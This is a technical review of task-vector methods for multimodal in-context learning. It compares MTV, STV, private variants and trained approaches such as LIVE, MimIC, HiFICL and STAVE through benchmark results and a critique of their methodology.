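An experiment in the appendix raises doubts about how much compressing many examples contributes. The vector for VILA-1.5 came from a single run with four demonstrations instead of 100 runs. This vector scored 57.4% on VizWiz, compared with 55.2% for the vector from 400 demonstrations, and 40.0% on OK-VQA, compared with 40.6%. With four demonstrations in the prompt, VILA-1.5 scored only 39.3% on VizWiz, so using the vector instead gained 18 points without any more demonstrations.

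Plain prompting with four demonstrations uses four labels, but MTV uses another 100 to choose the heads. This makes it a small training procedure, like the search on MAE-VQGAN. MTV also used extra labels in a text-only test with LLaMA 3 8B, the only test that compared it with a prompt containing 400 demonstrations. On translation from English to Spanish, that prompt scored 68.5% and the vector from 100 four-shot prompts scored 76.7%. A fairer comparison would let the prompting method use the extra labels too, for instance to choose the best demonstrations.

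Two other results suggest that the averages matter as well. When Huang, Mitra and colleagues selected demonstrations representative of the whole pool instead of random ones, Qwen-VL's score on VizWiz rose from 45.6% to 58.1%. If the examples for the head search stayed the same, the better averages must account for the gain. In the other test, they chose VILA-1.5's heads on VizWiz and filled them with averages from OK-VQA. The model scored 38.3% on OK-VQA, 5.5 points above its zero-shot score and 2.3 below its score with heads chosen for OK-VQA. It therefore kept most of the gain without a head search on OK-VQA. However, both datasets require short answers to questions about photographs, so the VizWiz heads may simply be the right ones for that format.

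Like the MAE-VQGAN experiments, neither test includes a control that replaces the averages with something uninformative, such as averages from an unrelated task.

Averaging also didn't reliably make the method more tolerant of bad examples. When one in four demonstrations came from the other dataset, the vector lost 2.2 points on VizWiz and 0.1 on OK-VQA, while four-shot prompting lost 1.0 and 0.5.

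### Flowers and birds

On two other datasets, the model has to identify species of flowers and birds. Each prompt shows one labelled photograph of each of two species, then asks which species is in a third photograph, and the model answers "A" or "B". Huang, Mitra and colleagues made the vector from 30% of the species and tested it on the other 70%. The two labelled photographs stayed in the prompt, so the vector supplemented the demonstrations instead of replacing them.

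| Model | Flowers, prompt only | Flowers, with MTV | Birds, prompt only | Birds, with MTV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-VL | 55.0 | 78.1 | 56.5 | 80.0 |
| Idefics2 | 82.8 | 83.8 | 88.7 | 89.8 |
| VILA-1.5 | 87.4 | 89.3 | 88.4 | 89.7 |
| Mantis | 87.4 | 89.8 | 84.0 | 89.7 |

Random guessing would score 50%, so Qwen-VL could hardly do the task from the prompt alone. The vector can't have contained the answers, because the test species were new and the correct letter varied at random. It must have contained information about how to do the task, most likely to compare the third photograph with the first two.

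A fixed rule, such as repeating the first demonstration's answer, can't explain the gain. The code in Huang, Mitra and colleagues' appendix puts the photograph of the matching species first in some prompts and second in others, so that rule would be right only about half the time.

Accuracy on flowers stopped improving after about 100 examples. The choice of heads also transferred between the two datasets. With heads chosen on flowers and averages from birds, VILA-1.5 scored 89.9% on birds, about the same as with heads chosen on birds.

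### Comparison with fine-tuning

Huang, Mitra and colleagues also fine-tuned a model on VizWiz with as many examples as MTV used. The fine-tuned model scored 62.0% on VizWiz, well above the standard vector's 45.6%, but only 25.1% on OK-VQA, where the original model had scored 58.6%. (The text attributes this result to VILA-1.5, but the table and its baselines are for Qwen-VL.) They conclude that fine-tuning causes overfitting and forgetting, while MTV generalises.

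The fine-tuned model does lose accuracy on OK-VQA, but comparing it with MTV is uneven because it had trained only on VizWiz, while MTV's score of 62.0% comes from a vector made for OK-VQA. The VizWiz vector might also lower accuracy on OK-VQA, for example by making the model answer "unanswerable" too often. The advantage of a vector is that the user can switch it off or replace it when the task changes. Fine-tuning has the same advantage if it trains a small removable add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged.

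### Memory and running time

The figures below are for VILA-1.5 on VizWiz. The column for MTV includes making the vector from 400 demonstrations.

| | No demonstrations | Four | Eight | 16 | MTV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peak memory (GB) | 17.4 | 18.3 | 19.0 | 20.6 | 19.8 |
| Minutes per 100 runs | 1.1 | 2.7 | 3.1 | 3.3 | 1.9 |

Once the vector exists, a query takes as long as one without demonstrations, about a third of the time needed for a 16-shot prompt. Making the vector takes more memory than running an eight-shot prompt.

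These rates give a rough idea of how many queries it takes for the vector to save more time than it took to build. A hundred four-shot runs take 2.7 minutes, and the 3,200 runs of the search would take about 35 minutes at the zero-shot rate. The vector saves two minutes per 100 queries compared with eight-shot prompting, so it would break even after about 1,900 queries. *Differentially Private Multimodal In-Context Learning* (Ngong, Reza and Near, 2026) later reports much longer times, with one to two hours for the averages and two to four for the search. At that speed, the break-even point would be around 10,000 queries.

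### What an average can keep

An average keeps what the runs have in common. Suppose a head's output in run t is c + s(t), where c is the same in every run and s(t) depends on the particular demonstrations and question. Over T runs the average is

c + (1/T) Σₜ s(t)

If the specific parts are independent and have no common direction, their average over T runs shrinks in proportion to 1/√T. With 100 runs, it is about a tenth as long as a single run's specific part. The rule and the answer format are part of c, so averaging preserves them, while a fact that occurs in one demonstration gets only a hundredth of the weight in the average.

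A prompt can handle such facts better because the query can look them up. If one demonstration shows a blue box and names the medicine in it, a question about the same box can attend to that demonstration and ignore the rest. A head's output at a token of the query is

Σ a(s) · v(s) over the demonstrations' tokens + Σ a(t) · v(t) over the query's tokens

where v is the information stored at a token and a is the attention to it. The weights a(s) depend on the query. MTV replaces the whole expression with the same numbers for every query, so it can't retrieve one demonstration when that one happens to be relevant. Qiu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *ICL-R*, start from a version of this formula. They point out that demonstrations both contribute information directly and change how the query's tokens attend to one another, and they train small modules to reproduce these effects.

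The benefit of many examples seems to depend on how much a task needs this kind of lookup. *Task-Aware Structured Memory for Dynamic Multi-modal In-Context Learning* (Chen, Chen and Shao, 2026) reports results for Qwen2-VL with full prompts. On OK-VQA, accuracy rose from 52.1% to 58.4% with five examples, and 15 more added only 0.2 points. On ImageNet-100, where the model sorts photographs into 100 classes, accuracy rose from 28.0% to 43.2% with 50 examples and 62.6% with 200. Each ImageNet-100 example can show what one class looks like and what it is called. Averaging over all the classes would blur these details, a problem the tests of MTV on flowers and birds avoided by putting both candidate species in the prompt.

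TASM uses a task vector to shrink the stored keys and values instead of replacing them. The vector is the direction from the average question to the average answer. TASM scores each stored token largely by how well its key aligns with this direction, and merges low-scoring image tokens with their neighbours. It also keeps a more detailed copy in ordinary memory and retrieves parts of it when a query seems to need them. TASM reduces memory use by up to 80%, a much smaller reduction than MTV's, but it preserves some access to individual examples.

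For many tasks, a model may have little to retrieve from individual examples. When dos Santos and colleagues blacked out the demonstration images in their captioning prompts, most models did about as well as before. Most of the benefit came from the text and format, so averaging such prompts would lose little that the models were using.

### Adding noise to protect the examples

Demonstrations can contain private information, such as medical scans or tax forms, and a model may reveal some of it in its answers. A vector made from the demonstrations could leak too. Ngong and colleagues adapted MTV to limit what anyone can learn about a single example, using a standard called differential privacy. An algorithm M satisfies it if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and any set O of possible outcomes,

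P[M(D) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε · P[M(D′) ∈ O] + δ

A smaller ε means more privacy. At ε = 1, changing one record can make an outcome at most about 2.7 times as likely, apart from a small allowance δ, which was 0.00001 here. Someone who starts out 50% sure that a record is in the data could become at most about 73% sure either way.

An average suits this purpose because each example has only a small influence on it, and a little random noise can hide a small influence. Ngong and colleagues split the private data into m = 100 separate groups, so that each example appears in only one run. They then shorten each run's activations to a length of at most C = 1 in each of the 32 layers, which limits a run's total length to √32 ≈ 5.66. By their calculation, changing one example can move the average by at most

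Δ = √32 · C / m ≈ 0.057

They add random noise in proportion to Δ/ε to every number in the average, and use the noisy average from then on. Further computation on a private result can't make it less private, so the model can answer any number of queries without additional privacy loss. In earlier methods for text, the privacy loss grew with the number of demonstrations or generated tokens.

The value of Δ seems too low by a factor of two. Changing an example replaces one run's activations, and the new ones could point in the opposite direction, which would move the average by 0.113. With the same noise, the guarantee would then be closer to ε = 2. The guarantee also applies to single examples, so a person who contributed several photographs would get less protection.

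On VizWiz, Qwen-VL scored 50.4% at ε = 1, compared with 54.6% without noise and about 35% without demonstrations. Ngong and colleagues describe this as retaining 92% of MTV's performance, but that figure includes what the model can do without any vector. With noise, the model kept about 78% of the 19-point gain from MTV. The four-point loss is uncertain, because a second report of the same setting gives 49.1% with a spread of 10.3 points over three random seeds.

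At ε = 1, the inserted values are mostly noise, so it is surprising that accuracy held up so well. After the shortening, each layer's average has a length of at most 1, while the noise is about 0.21 for each of the layer's 4,096 numbers, for a total length of 0.21 × √4,096, or about 13. The average might still have an effect, because the noise points in random directions and is small along any one of them. But accuracy stayed between 48.7% and 50.6% when the number of groups went from 50 to 1,000, even though this makes the noise 20 times smaller. This suggests that much of the gain on VizWiz comes from which heads the method overwrites, and less from the values it inserts. Inserting pure noise would test this directly, and would also help explain why VILA-1.5 succeeded with only four demonstrations.

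The search for heads also needs labelled examples. In the main version, these come from a public dataset with a similar task, so they don't weaken the privacy guarantee. A second version, which uses only private data, runs an ordinary search, keeps the 12 sets of heads that come up most often, and adds noise when choosing among them. The privacy proof covers the final choice but not the list of 12, which also depends on the private data, so the guarantee looks incomplete. The results for this version are also inconsistent. One table gives 77.2% on VizWiz, far above even the fine-tuned model's score, and another gives 50.4% for what appears to be the same setting.

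On flowers, the noisy vector scored 96.2% and the clean one 76.8%. Ngong and colleagues attribute the gap to a weak result for the clean vector rather than an exceptionally good result for the noisy one. They also suggest that shortening removes extreme activations and that noise can make a model more robust.

Results were weak on the medical datasets, which are closest to the intended use. For Qwen-VL on questions about radiology images, MTV without noise scored only 1.7 points higher than the bare query, so there was little improvement for the private method to preserve. With Idefics2, the private method failed on both radiology and pathology images.

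## Choosing which heads to change and what to insert

MTV learns which heads to overwrite and fills each with a plain average over many runs. In *Where and What Matters*, Ma, Gou and colleagues criticize both the selection and the averaging. They observe that repeated searches pick different heads, some of which have little or no effect on the output, and argue that averaging erases detail about the task.

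The first problem arises because patching a head with no effect changes the loss only through noise, so the head's probability stays near its random starting value and the final draw includes or omits it by chance. Such a head is harmless, though, so an unstable choice of heads need not make accuracy unstable. Huang, Mitra and colleagues found that MTV's accuracy on VizWiz had a standard deviation of only 0.4 to 0.9 points over five random seeds, although they may not have repeated the search for each seed.

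Ma and colleagues propose Sensitivity-aware Task Vectors (STV), which find the heads by direct measurement and use the search to choose the values.

### Measuring how much each head changes

The measurement compares two runs on the same query, one with four demonstrations in the prompt and one without. If A_c(h, t) is the output of head h at the last token with the demonstrations of prompt t, and A_q(h, t) its output on the query alone, the head's sensitivity is

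Δ(h) = (1/T) Σₜ ‖ A_c(h, t) − A_q(h, t) ‖

where ‖ ‖ is the length of a vector. If a head outputs (1, 2) without demonstrations and (4, 6) with them, the difference is (3, 4), which has a length of 5. Ma and colleagues average these lengths over 100 prompts and keep the 64 heads with the highest scores, out of 1,024 in Qwen-VL.

Mostly the same heads stood out with 100 samples as with 500, so the measurement is repeatable. The heads differed between tasks (VizWiz and OK-VQA) and between models (Qwen-VL and Idefics2), so an experimenter has to measure them again for each task and model.

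### Sixteen candidates for each head

For each of the 64 heads, Ma and colleagues collect the outputs from the runs with demonstrations and group them into 16 clusters by similarity. The centre of each cluster becomes a candidate for insertion. With 100 runs, a cluster contains about six on average, so its centre keeps more of what is specific to those runs than an average over all 100 does.

Suppose a head outputs a single number, near 5 when the photograph doesn't show what the question asks about and near −5 when it does. If the two cases are equally common, the average is 0, a value the head never produces. Clustering keeps 5 and −5 as separate candidates.

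There are 16^64, or about 10^77, ways to choose one of 16 candidates for each of 64 heads, too many to test individually. STV therefore uses REINFORCE again, but to learn a probability for each candidate instead of each head. It then gives each head its most probable candidate. This removes one source of inconsistency in MTV, which draws at random.

Each head outputs 128 numbers, so the finished task vector has 64 × 128 = 8,192 numbers. This vector only partly addresses the complaint about lost detail, because the candidates are still averages and every query receives the same 64 averages. In the example above, the search has to pick either 5 or −5 for all questions, including those for which it is wrong.

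### Gains over MTV

The table gives the percentage of correct answers that Ma and colleagues report. The last three datasets require the model to identify textures, flowers and birds.

| Model | Method | VizWiz | OK-VQA | Textures | Flowers | Birds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-VL | No demonstrations | 35.2 | 57.8 | 55.1 | 55.2 | 56.5 |
| Qwen-VL | Four demonstrations | 42.0 | 54.6 | 55.5 | 54.7 | 56.2 |
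| Qwen-VL | MTV | 45.6 | 60.5 | 76.5 | 78.1 | 80.0 |
| Qwen-VL | STV | 58.3 | 61.9 | 80.5 | 81.5 | 82.3 |
| Idefics2 | No demonstrations | 31.3 | 52.4 | 88.7 | 82.8 | 88.7 |
| Idefics2 | Four demonstrations | 40.8 | 51.5 | 89.1 | 84.3 | 87.3 |
| Idefics2 | MTV | 52.5 | 53.0 | 89.1 | 83.8 | 89.8 |
| Idefics2 | STV | 60.6 | 54.1 | 92.5 | 86.7 | 90.2 |

STV beat MTV by 12.7 and 8.1 points on VizWiz, but only by 1.4 and 1.1 on OK-VQA and by 2.3 and 0.4 on birds. (Some of the averages that Ma and colleagues print don't match these scores. For Qwen-VL they give STV a lead of 3.2 points over MTV, while the five columns give 4.8.)

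The large gap between MTV and STV on VizWiz depends on MTV's standard setting, which uses random demonstrations. With representative demonstrations, Qwen-VL reached 58.1% using MTV and 61.9% using STV, a gap of less than four points.

STV took 88 seconds to find the heads, compared with 6,000 for MTV. This difference is plausible, since STV's measurement needs about 200 runs of the model and MTV's search needs 3,200. But the 88 seconds exclude STV's subsequent search for the values to insert, and Ma and colleagues do not report how long that takes. Both methods need 0.49 seconds per query once the vector exists.

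Ma and colleagues also varied the number of heads and the number of clusters separately on VizWiz with Qwen-VL. Accuracy rose from 35.2% to 49.2% as they overwrote more of the most sensitive heads, then dropped sharply beyond 300. With 300 heads, increasing the number of clusters added another 9.1 points, with no further gain beyond about 32 clusters. If the first experiment inserted plain averages, 3.6 points of STV's lead over MTV come from the choice of heads and 9.1 from the choice of values.

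These two gains add up to exactly 58.3%, the main result, so that score may come from 300 heads and about 32 clusters, although Ma and colleagues give 64 heads and 16 clusters as their setting. With 300 heads, the vector would have 38,400 numbers instead of 8,192 and would overwrite 29% of the model's heads.

### Baselines that differ between papers

Ma and colleagues also tested methods designed for text models, and these often did worse than no intervention. On flowers with Idefics2, Hendel and colleagues' method of overwriting the hidden state lowered accuracy from 82.8% to 51.0%, about the level of guessing between two species. Function vectors scored 54.4% and in-context vectors 48.6%. On OK-VQA with Qwen-VL, overwriting the hidden state gave 40.1%, nearly 18 points below the model's score without demonstrations.

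Losses this large probably come more from how the experimenters set up the methods than from the vectors themselves. On OK-VQA with Qwen-VL, the function vector scored 52.8% for Ma and colleagues but 59.0% for Huang, Mitra and colleagues, slightly above their zero-shot score. In *Two Vectors Replace In-Context Demos*, Ding, Shi and Zhang (2026) reran many of these methods under one protocol. On Idefics2, accuracy with the overwritten hidden state or the in-context vector stayed close to zero-shot.

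Even ordinary prompting with four demonstrations gave Qwen-VL different scores on OK-VQA, with 54.6% for Ma and colleagues and 62.0% for Huang, Mitra and colleagues. STV's 61.9% is about seven points above the first score but no higher than the second. MTV's score also varies, from 62.0% in its original paper to 60.5% in the comparison with STV. The evidence that STV improves on MTV on OK-VQA with Qwen-VL is therefore weak.

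The version of the model can matter as much as the method. Ding and colleagues used the chat release of Qwen-VL, which scored 45.5% on VizWiz without demonstrations. That is ten points above the zero-shot score in the other two papers and about the same as the score they report for MTV.

On flowers and birds, the baseline is unclear. The scores that Ma and colleagues list as zero-shot match, or nearly match, those that Huang, Mitra and colleagues obtained with a labelled photograph of each candidate species in the prompt. MTV's scores on these datasets also come from prompts with those photographs. Ma and colleagues write that they tested STV with zero-shot prompts, so the methods may not have received the same information.

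### Does the most sensitive head carry the task?

A head whose output is the same with and without demonstrations can't be carrying information from them, so ignoring such heads makes sense. But a head's output can change without carrying information about the task, because demonstrations also make the prompt longer and add other images and questions, any of which can alter the output. The formula also doesn't adjust for a head's usual output size, so a head that produces large vectors can score highly even if its output changes by a small proportion.

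Averaging lengths also discards direction. Suppose one head's output changes by +5 in every run, and another's changes by +5 in half the runs and −5 in the rest. Both have a sensitivity of 5, but the first could be encoding the task, which is the same in every run, while the second seems to be encoding something that varies, such as the content of the demonstrations. Averaging the changes before measuring their length would give 5 for the first head and 0 for the second.

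In text models, a head's activity can be a poor guide to its causal effect. Opiełka and colleagues found that the heads that encoded a relation consistently across formats were mostly not the ones with the largest causal effects. In each of their models, the top 20 heads by consistency and the top 20 by causal effect had at most four heads in common. Most heads had a causal effect near zero.

Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, removed heads from 12 language models to see which ones few-shot accuracy depends on. They compared function-vector heads, which they identified by causal effect, with induction heads, which attend to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. Removing function-vector heads lowered accuracy the most. Removing induction heads also seemed to do some damage, but a few heads are of both kinds,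 and the two kinds' scores are correlated. When Yin and Steinhardt left the top function-vector heads in place, removing induction heads from models with more than a billion parameters did about as little harm as removing random heads.

Some of the sensitive heads' apparent importance could come from a similar overlap. STV's ablation shows that overwriting these heads as a group raises accuracy, which is causal evidence, but it doesn't show that they work better than other heads. STV lacks a comparison with randomly chosen heads from the same layers, using the same clustering and search. With 300 heads and a learned choice of values for each, random heads might do well too.

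Testing heads one at a time would mean inserting each head's average into a run without demonstrations and measuring how much the probability of the correct answer rises. With 25 queries for each of 1,024 heads, this would take 25,600 runs, or about three and a half hours at 0.49 seconds each. Testing only the 300 most sensitive heads would take about an hour. Filtering by sensitivity first could therefore save time, but it might miss heads whose small changes have large effects.

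Another improvement would be to measure sensitivity against a better baseline, such as demonstrations with shuffled answers, which Todd and colleagues used. This would filter out heads that respond only to a longer prompt or additional images, as well as heads that carry only the answer format, though the answer format may account for much of the gain on VizWiz.

### Reading heads instead of overwriting them

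*Enhancing Few-Shot Vision-Language Classification with Large Multimodal Model Features* (Mitra, Huang and colleagues, 2024) provides separate evidence on how few heads are enough. Its method leaves the model's activations unchanged and classifies inputs directly using the outputs of selected heads, called Sparse Attention Vectors.

Suppose the task is to decide whether a claim about an image is true or hallucinated.

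1. The experimenter runs the model on 20 labelled examples of each kind, without demonstrations in the prompt, and records every head's output at the last token.
2. For each head, they average the outputs for each label, which gives one "true" vector and one "hallucinated" vector.
3. They check how many of the labelled examples each head classifies correctly when the label is the one whose average has the higher cosine similarity with the head's output. They keep the 20 most accurate heads.
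4. For a new input, each of these heads votes for the nearer label, and the majority wins.

The table gives results for LLaVA-OneVision-7B, a late-fusion model. All three methods used the same number of examples. LoRA fine-tunes a model by training a small add-on to its weights. In the third column, the model gets credit only if it correctly answers two questions about each of two similar images.

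| Method | Hallucinated claims | Unsafe requests | Similar images | Satellite images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 34.7 | 31.4 | 27.0 | 66.5 |
| MTV | 37.3 | 32.9 | 30.7 | 65.5 |
| LoRA | 78.3 | 90.0 | 32.4 | 85.0 |
| Sparse Attention Vectors | 80.8 | 94.3 | 35.1 | 86.7 |

The first two tasks exaggerate the gains because each has only two labels and the model's own answers were right about a third of the time. If all those answers were a clear yes or no, reversing them would have given accuracies of 65% and 69%. The labelled examples therefore correct a strong bias as well as extracting information the model didn't use.

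Using more than 20 heads barely helped. Mitra and colleagues describe this as fewer than 5% of the heads, and it would be 2% in a model with 1,024. Using the outputs of two whole layers instead lowered accuracy on all three tasks they tested, including from 35.1% to 28.4% on similar images. Heads at the last token worked best. Heads at a middle token still classified satellite images with 82.7% accuracy, but they scored only 49.8% on hallucinated claims, where the model has to compare an image with a statement.

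These results don't show that 20 heads are enough to control a model. The vectors identify the correct label for a particular input, while a task vector has to make the model perform the task on any input. It is also easier to read information from heads than to change the model's behavior through them, because a classifier can ignore all the other heads, whereas their outputs still affect the model after a vector is inserted. The model answered poorly on hallucinated claims even though it had heads that could separate the labels with 80.8% accuracy, which shows that a head can contain information that the rest of the network barely uses.

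The useful heads also depend on the task. Heads chosen to detect unsafe requests scored 55.3% at detecting hallucinated claims, about 25 points below the heads chosen for hallucinated claims. Mitra and colleagues present this as generalisation because it beats the model's own answers, but it is only slightly better than guessing between two labels.

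## Training the vector instead of extracting it

MTV and STV use labelled examples to decide what to insert and where, but the values they insert always come from runs with demonstrations. Gradient descent can instead adjust these values directly, as Fu and colleagues did with their relation vectors. Most methods that do this for vision-language models start from a formula for how demonstrations affect an attention head, and differ in how much of the formula they keep.

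### Demonstrations as a shift

At each position, a head compares a vector q with the key k of every token it can attend to. It then averages the tokens' values, with weights proportional to exp(q · k). Suppose some of these tokens belong to the demonstrations and the rest to the new input. Let Z_D be the sum of exp(q · k) over the demonstrations' tokens, and o_D the weighted average of their values alone. Z_X and o_X are the same quantities for the new input. The head's output is

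output = (Z_D · o_D + Z_X · o_X) / (Z_D + Z_X)

The share of attention that goes to the demonstrations is μ = Z_D / (Z_D + Z_X), so

output = (1 − μ) · o_X + μ · o_D = o_X + μ · (o_D − o_X)

Without demonstrations, the head would output o_X. The demonstrations add the vector μ · (o_D − o_X), which shifts the result.

Suppose two demonstration tokens have the values (4, 0) and (0, 4), and exp(q · k) is 3 for the first and 1 for the second. Then Z_D = 4 and o_D = (3, 1). If the new input has Z_X = 12 and o_X = (1, 1), μ is 4/16 = 0.25 and the shift is 0.25 × (2, 0) = (0.5, 0).

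Both the size and the direction of the shift depend on the input. If Z_X is 4 instead of 12, μ rises to 0.5 and the shift doubles to (1, 0). If Z_X stays at 12 but q matches the other demonstration token better, so that the scores are 1 and 3, o_D becomes (1, 3) and the shift becomes (0, 0.5). A fixed vector can therefore only approximate the shift.

The formula is exact for one head in one layer. Ding and colleagues point out that o_X in a deeper layer differs from what the head would output without demonstrations, because earlier layers have already changed the input's hidden states.

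### Three approximations of the shift

The crudest approximation uses the same shift for every input. *LIVE* (Peng, Hao and colleagues, 2024) trains one vector v(ℓ) and one weight α(ℓ) for each layer, and adds α(ℓ) · v(ℓ) to the layer's output at every token. For a model with 32 layers and hidden states of 4,096 numbers, it trains 131,104 numbers.

For each training question, the frozen model first answers with 32 randomly chosen demonstrations in the prompt. It then answers without them but with the vectors added, and training brings the second set of output probabilities closer to the first. A second term in the loss rewards the correct answer. The demonstrations change from question to question, so the vectors can only learn the effect that the demonstrations have in common.

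Peng and colleagues used Idefics-9B, the predecessor of Idefics2. After training on 8,000 examples, LIVE scored 58.5% on VQAv2, compared with 56.2% for 32 demonstrations in the prompt and 29.3% for the query alone.

Jiang, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Mimic In-Context Learning for Multimodal Tasks*, argue that LIVE departs from the formula in three ways. The shift belongs inside the attention heads, each head needs its own, and its size should depend on the input. Their method, MimIC, therefore replaces a head's output with

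o_X + μ̃(q) · v, with μ̃(q) = exp(f(q)) / (exp(f(q)) + Z_X)

where v is a trained vector for that head and f is a trained linear function that estimates log Z_D. In the example above, v = (2, 0) could reproduce the shifts (0.5, 0) and (1, 0), but not (0, 0.5), because the direction is fixed. Each head has 257 trained numbers, or 263,168 in total for 1,024 heads. MimIC also imitates the run with demonstrations more closely than LIVE does, by matching the hidden states at every layer and not just the output.

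With 1,000 training examples on Idefics-9B, MimIC scored 59.6% on VQAv2 and LIVE scored 53.7%. When Jiang and colleagues held the size of each head's shift constant, MimIC's accuracy fell to 58.0%, so letting the size vary with the input accounts for less than a third of the gap between the two methods.

*HiFICL* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lets the direction vary too. It replaces the shift with eight trained virtual keys and eight trained virtual values for every head. These enter the softmax alongside the real tokens, as demonstrations would, so the formula applies in full and could produce all three shifts in the example. HiFICL trains only on correct answers and doesn't imitate a run with demonstrations.

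The virtual keys and values bring the total to about 2.2 million trained parameters. Li and colleagues write each head's key matrix and value matrix as a product of two smaller matrices, 8 × r and r × 128, and say this compression limits overfitting. But at their usual setting of r = 8, the two factors contain 1,088 parameters, more than the 1,024 in the full matrix. Removing the factorisation from the keys or the values still lowered VQAv2 accuracy by 1.5 to 2.8 points, so the factorisation probably helps by changing the course of training.

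### Two vectors at the input

STAVE, the method of Ding and colleagues, trains two vectors instead of using the formula. The vectors contain 8,192 numbers in all for Idefics2, and STAVE adds them to the prompt's embeddings before the first layer. In a prompt that ends in "Answer:", it adds the readout vector to the word "Answer" and the colon, which is the last token. It adds the context vector to nearly all the other tokens, including those of the image and the question. STAVE divides each vector by the square root of the number of tokens that receive it. With 100 context tokens, each receives the context vector divided by 10.

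Ding and colleagues argue for acting at the input because a change to the embeddings passes through every layer, while a change made after a given layer can affect only later ones. They also prove that, if the changes are small and the layers meet a mild condition, then for any combination of changes at later layers, some change to the embeddings has the same effect on the first answer token. But the embedding change in this proof can differ for every token of every prompt, so the proof doesn't show that two shared vectors can achieve the same effect.

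The last argument is that adding keys, as demonstrations and HiFICL's virtual keys do, can't change the ratio of a head's attention between the image and the question. If a head gives 60% of its attention to the image and 40% to the question, and the added keys take a quarter of the total, the shares fall to 45% and 30%, which is still 3 to 2. Changing the embeddings changes q and k themselves, so it can move attention from the question to the image. But the limit on added keys holds only within a layer. Demonstrations also alter the hidden states, so they can change the ratio in later layers.

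Experiments give some support for training the vectors at the input. When Ding and colleagues trained the same two vectors for later layers instead, the input was best or tied for best in all four comparisons. In *Task Vectors, Learned Not Extracted*, Yang, Cho and colleagues (2025) trained a single vector for the last token at each layer in turn in text-only models, and early layers also worked best. However, trained vectors kept some of their effect in late layers, where extracted vectors fail, so that failure doesn't prove that late layers can't use a task vector. A vector trained for a late layer may work differently, for instance by directly favouring possible answer words.

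Ding and colleagues use two vectors because a single one would go mostly to tokens where it has little effect. Before any training, they measured how strongly small changes to each group of tokens would affect Idefics2's loss on identifying flowers. Image tokens made up 61% of the tokens but contributed 0.002% of the squared gradient, while the answer word and the last token made up 1.9% and contributed 76%. The split mattered much less on images than these figures suggest. On VQAv2, Idefics2 scored 73.5% with two vectors and 72.8% with one, whereas on 18 text tasks the difference was often 30 points or more.

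### The methods under one protocol

Ding and colleagues trained all the methods on the same 1,000 examples per dataset. The table gives their results for Idefics2. The COCO column gives CIDEr scores, which measure how closely the model's image captions match the wording of human-written ones (higher is better). The last column gives the time to the first token for a VQAv2 query on an H200 GPU. Prompt tuning, an older technique, here inserts 20 trained tokens at the start of the prompt.

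| Method | Trained numbers | VQAv2 | OK-VQA | COCO | First token (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No demonstrations | 0 | 47.6 | 29.5 | 80.5 | 98 |
| 8 demonstrations | 0 | 67.4 | 57.4 | 119.3 | 1,430 |
| 16 demonstrations | 0 | 67.6 | 56.2 | 129.5 | 2,854 |
| 32 demonstrations | 0 | 53.8 | 52.1 | 122.4 | 5,877 |
| LoRA | 17.6 million | 71.1 | 59.2 | 132.8 | 116 |
| Prompt tuning | 81,920 | 72.8 | 59.2 | 131.0 | n/a |
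| LIVE | 131,104 | 69.7 | 58.2 | 128.2 | 101 |
| MimIC | 263,168 | 71.3 | 59.7 | 132.4 | 106 |
| HiFICL | 2.2 million | 71.6 | 60.3 | 128.7 | 108 |
| STAVE | 8,192 | 73.4 | 61.0 | 134.2 | 98 |

Every trained method beat prompting with eight demonstrations on all three datasets. Going from 16 to 32 demonstrations lowered Idefics2's accuracy on VQAv2 by 14 points, and Li and colleagues found a similar drop with the same model, so a long prompt is a poor baseline for it.

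Following the attention formula more closely helped only up to a point. MimIC beat LIVE on all three datasets. HiFICL, which keeps the whole formula, matched MimIC on VQAv2 but did worse on captions, despite having eight times as many trained parameters. In Li and colleagues' experiments, HiFICL had beaten MimIC by 2.8 points on VQAv2.

STAVE's lead is small enough to depend on the setup. For every trained method, the table reports the score from the epoch that did best on the evaluation data, which inflates the results. Ding and colleagues chose STAVE's learning rate separately for each dataset, but used the settings from the original papers for LIVE, MimIC and HiFICL. On OK-VQA, STAVE beat all the others only at learning rates between 0.0007 and 0.002. LoRA's results show how much such details can matter. With the same model and number of training examples, it scored 66.5% on VQAv2 for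 Jiang and colleagues, 69.1% for Li and colleagues and 71.1% for Ding and colleagues. This 4.6-point range is larger than STAVE's lead over any of the other trained methods.

The savings over prompting depend much less on the setup. Thirty-two demonstrations lengthen the prompt from 128 tokens to 3,717, make the first token take 60 times as long and raise peak memory from 16.5 to 68.7 GiB. The trained methods differ only modestly by comparison. STAVE adds no computation after the first layer's input, so generating 20 tokens takes 560 milliseconds, the same as without a vector. LIVE takes 629 milliseconds, MimIC 713 and HiFICL 767.

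### Flowers, birds and extracted vectors

A second set of experiments covers VizWiz, OK-VQA and the classification of textures, flowers and birds. Here Ding and colleagues chose the epoch on separate validation data, which is fairer. The classification prompt lists two classes, and the model answers with the letter of the right one. The prompt leaves out the labelled photographs that MTV's original test included.

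STAVE had the best average with both Idefics2 and Qwen-VL, but HiFICL led by up to 1.7 points in four of the six classification results: birds with Idefics2 and all three datasets with Qwen-VL. The test species never appear in training. Ding and colleagues suggest that HiFICL can add visual detail specific to the query in every layer, whereas STAVE depends on distinctions the frozen model already makes.

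Training more parameters can also lower accuracy. On OK-VQA, Qwen-VL scored 57.5% without intervention. Prompt tuning, LIVE, MimIC and HiFICL all reduced that score, while STAVE raised it to 62.4%.

The same experiments also tested vectors extracted from demonstrations. Over the five datasets, Idefics2 averaged 70.6% without intervention, 75.7% with MTV and 76.7% with STV, compared with 77.7% for LIVE and 81.2% for MimIC. STV's finished vector has as many numbers as STAVE's, so size doesn't explain its lower average. With Qwen-VL, STV averaged about four points below MTV, mostly because of an unstable result on textures. The clear lead over MTV that STV had in its original paper didn't carry over to these experiments.

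Simpler extraction methods did worse on question answering. In experiments by Jiang and colleagues, Hendel and colleagues' task vector lowered Idefics2's VQAv2 accuracy from 55.4% to 47.1%, and the function vector lowered it to 36.5%. But both considerably improved captions.

Extraction can still come close to training if the method learns how to weight what it extracts. On 18 text tasks with five language models, function vectors averaged 48.2% and Hendel and colleagues' vectors 75.8%. SITE, a newer method that also inserts activations from demonstrations but learns how much weight to give each head, reached 91.0%, compared with 91.5% for STAVE and 90.8% for prompts with 15 demonstrations.

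### What the vectors bring out

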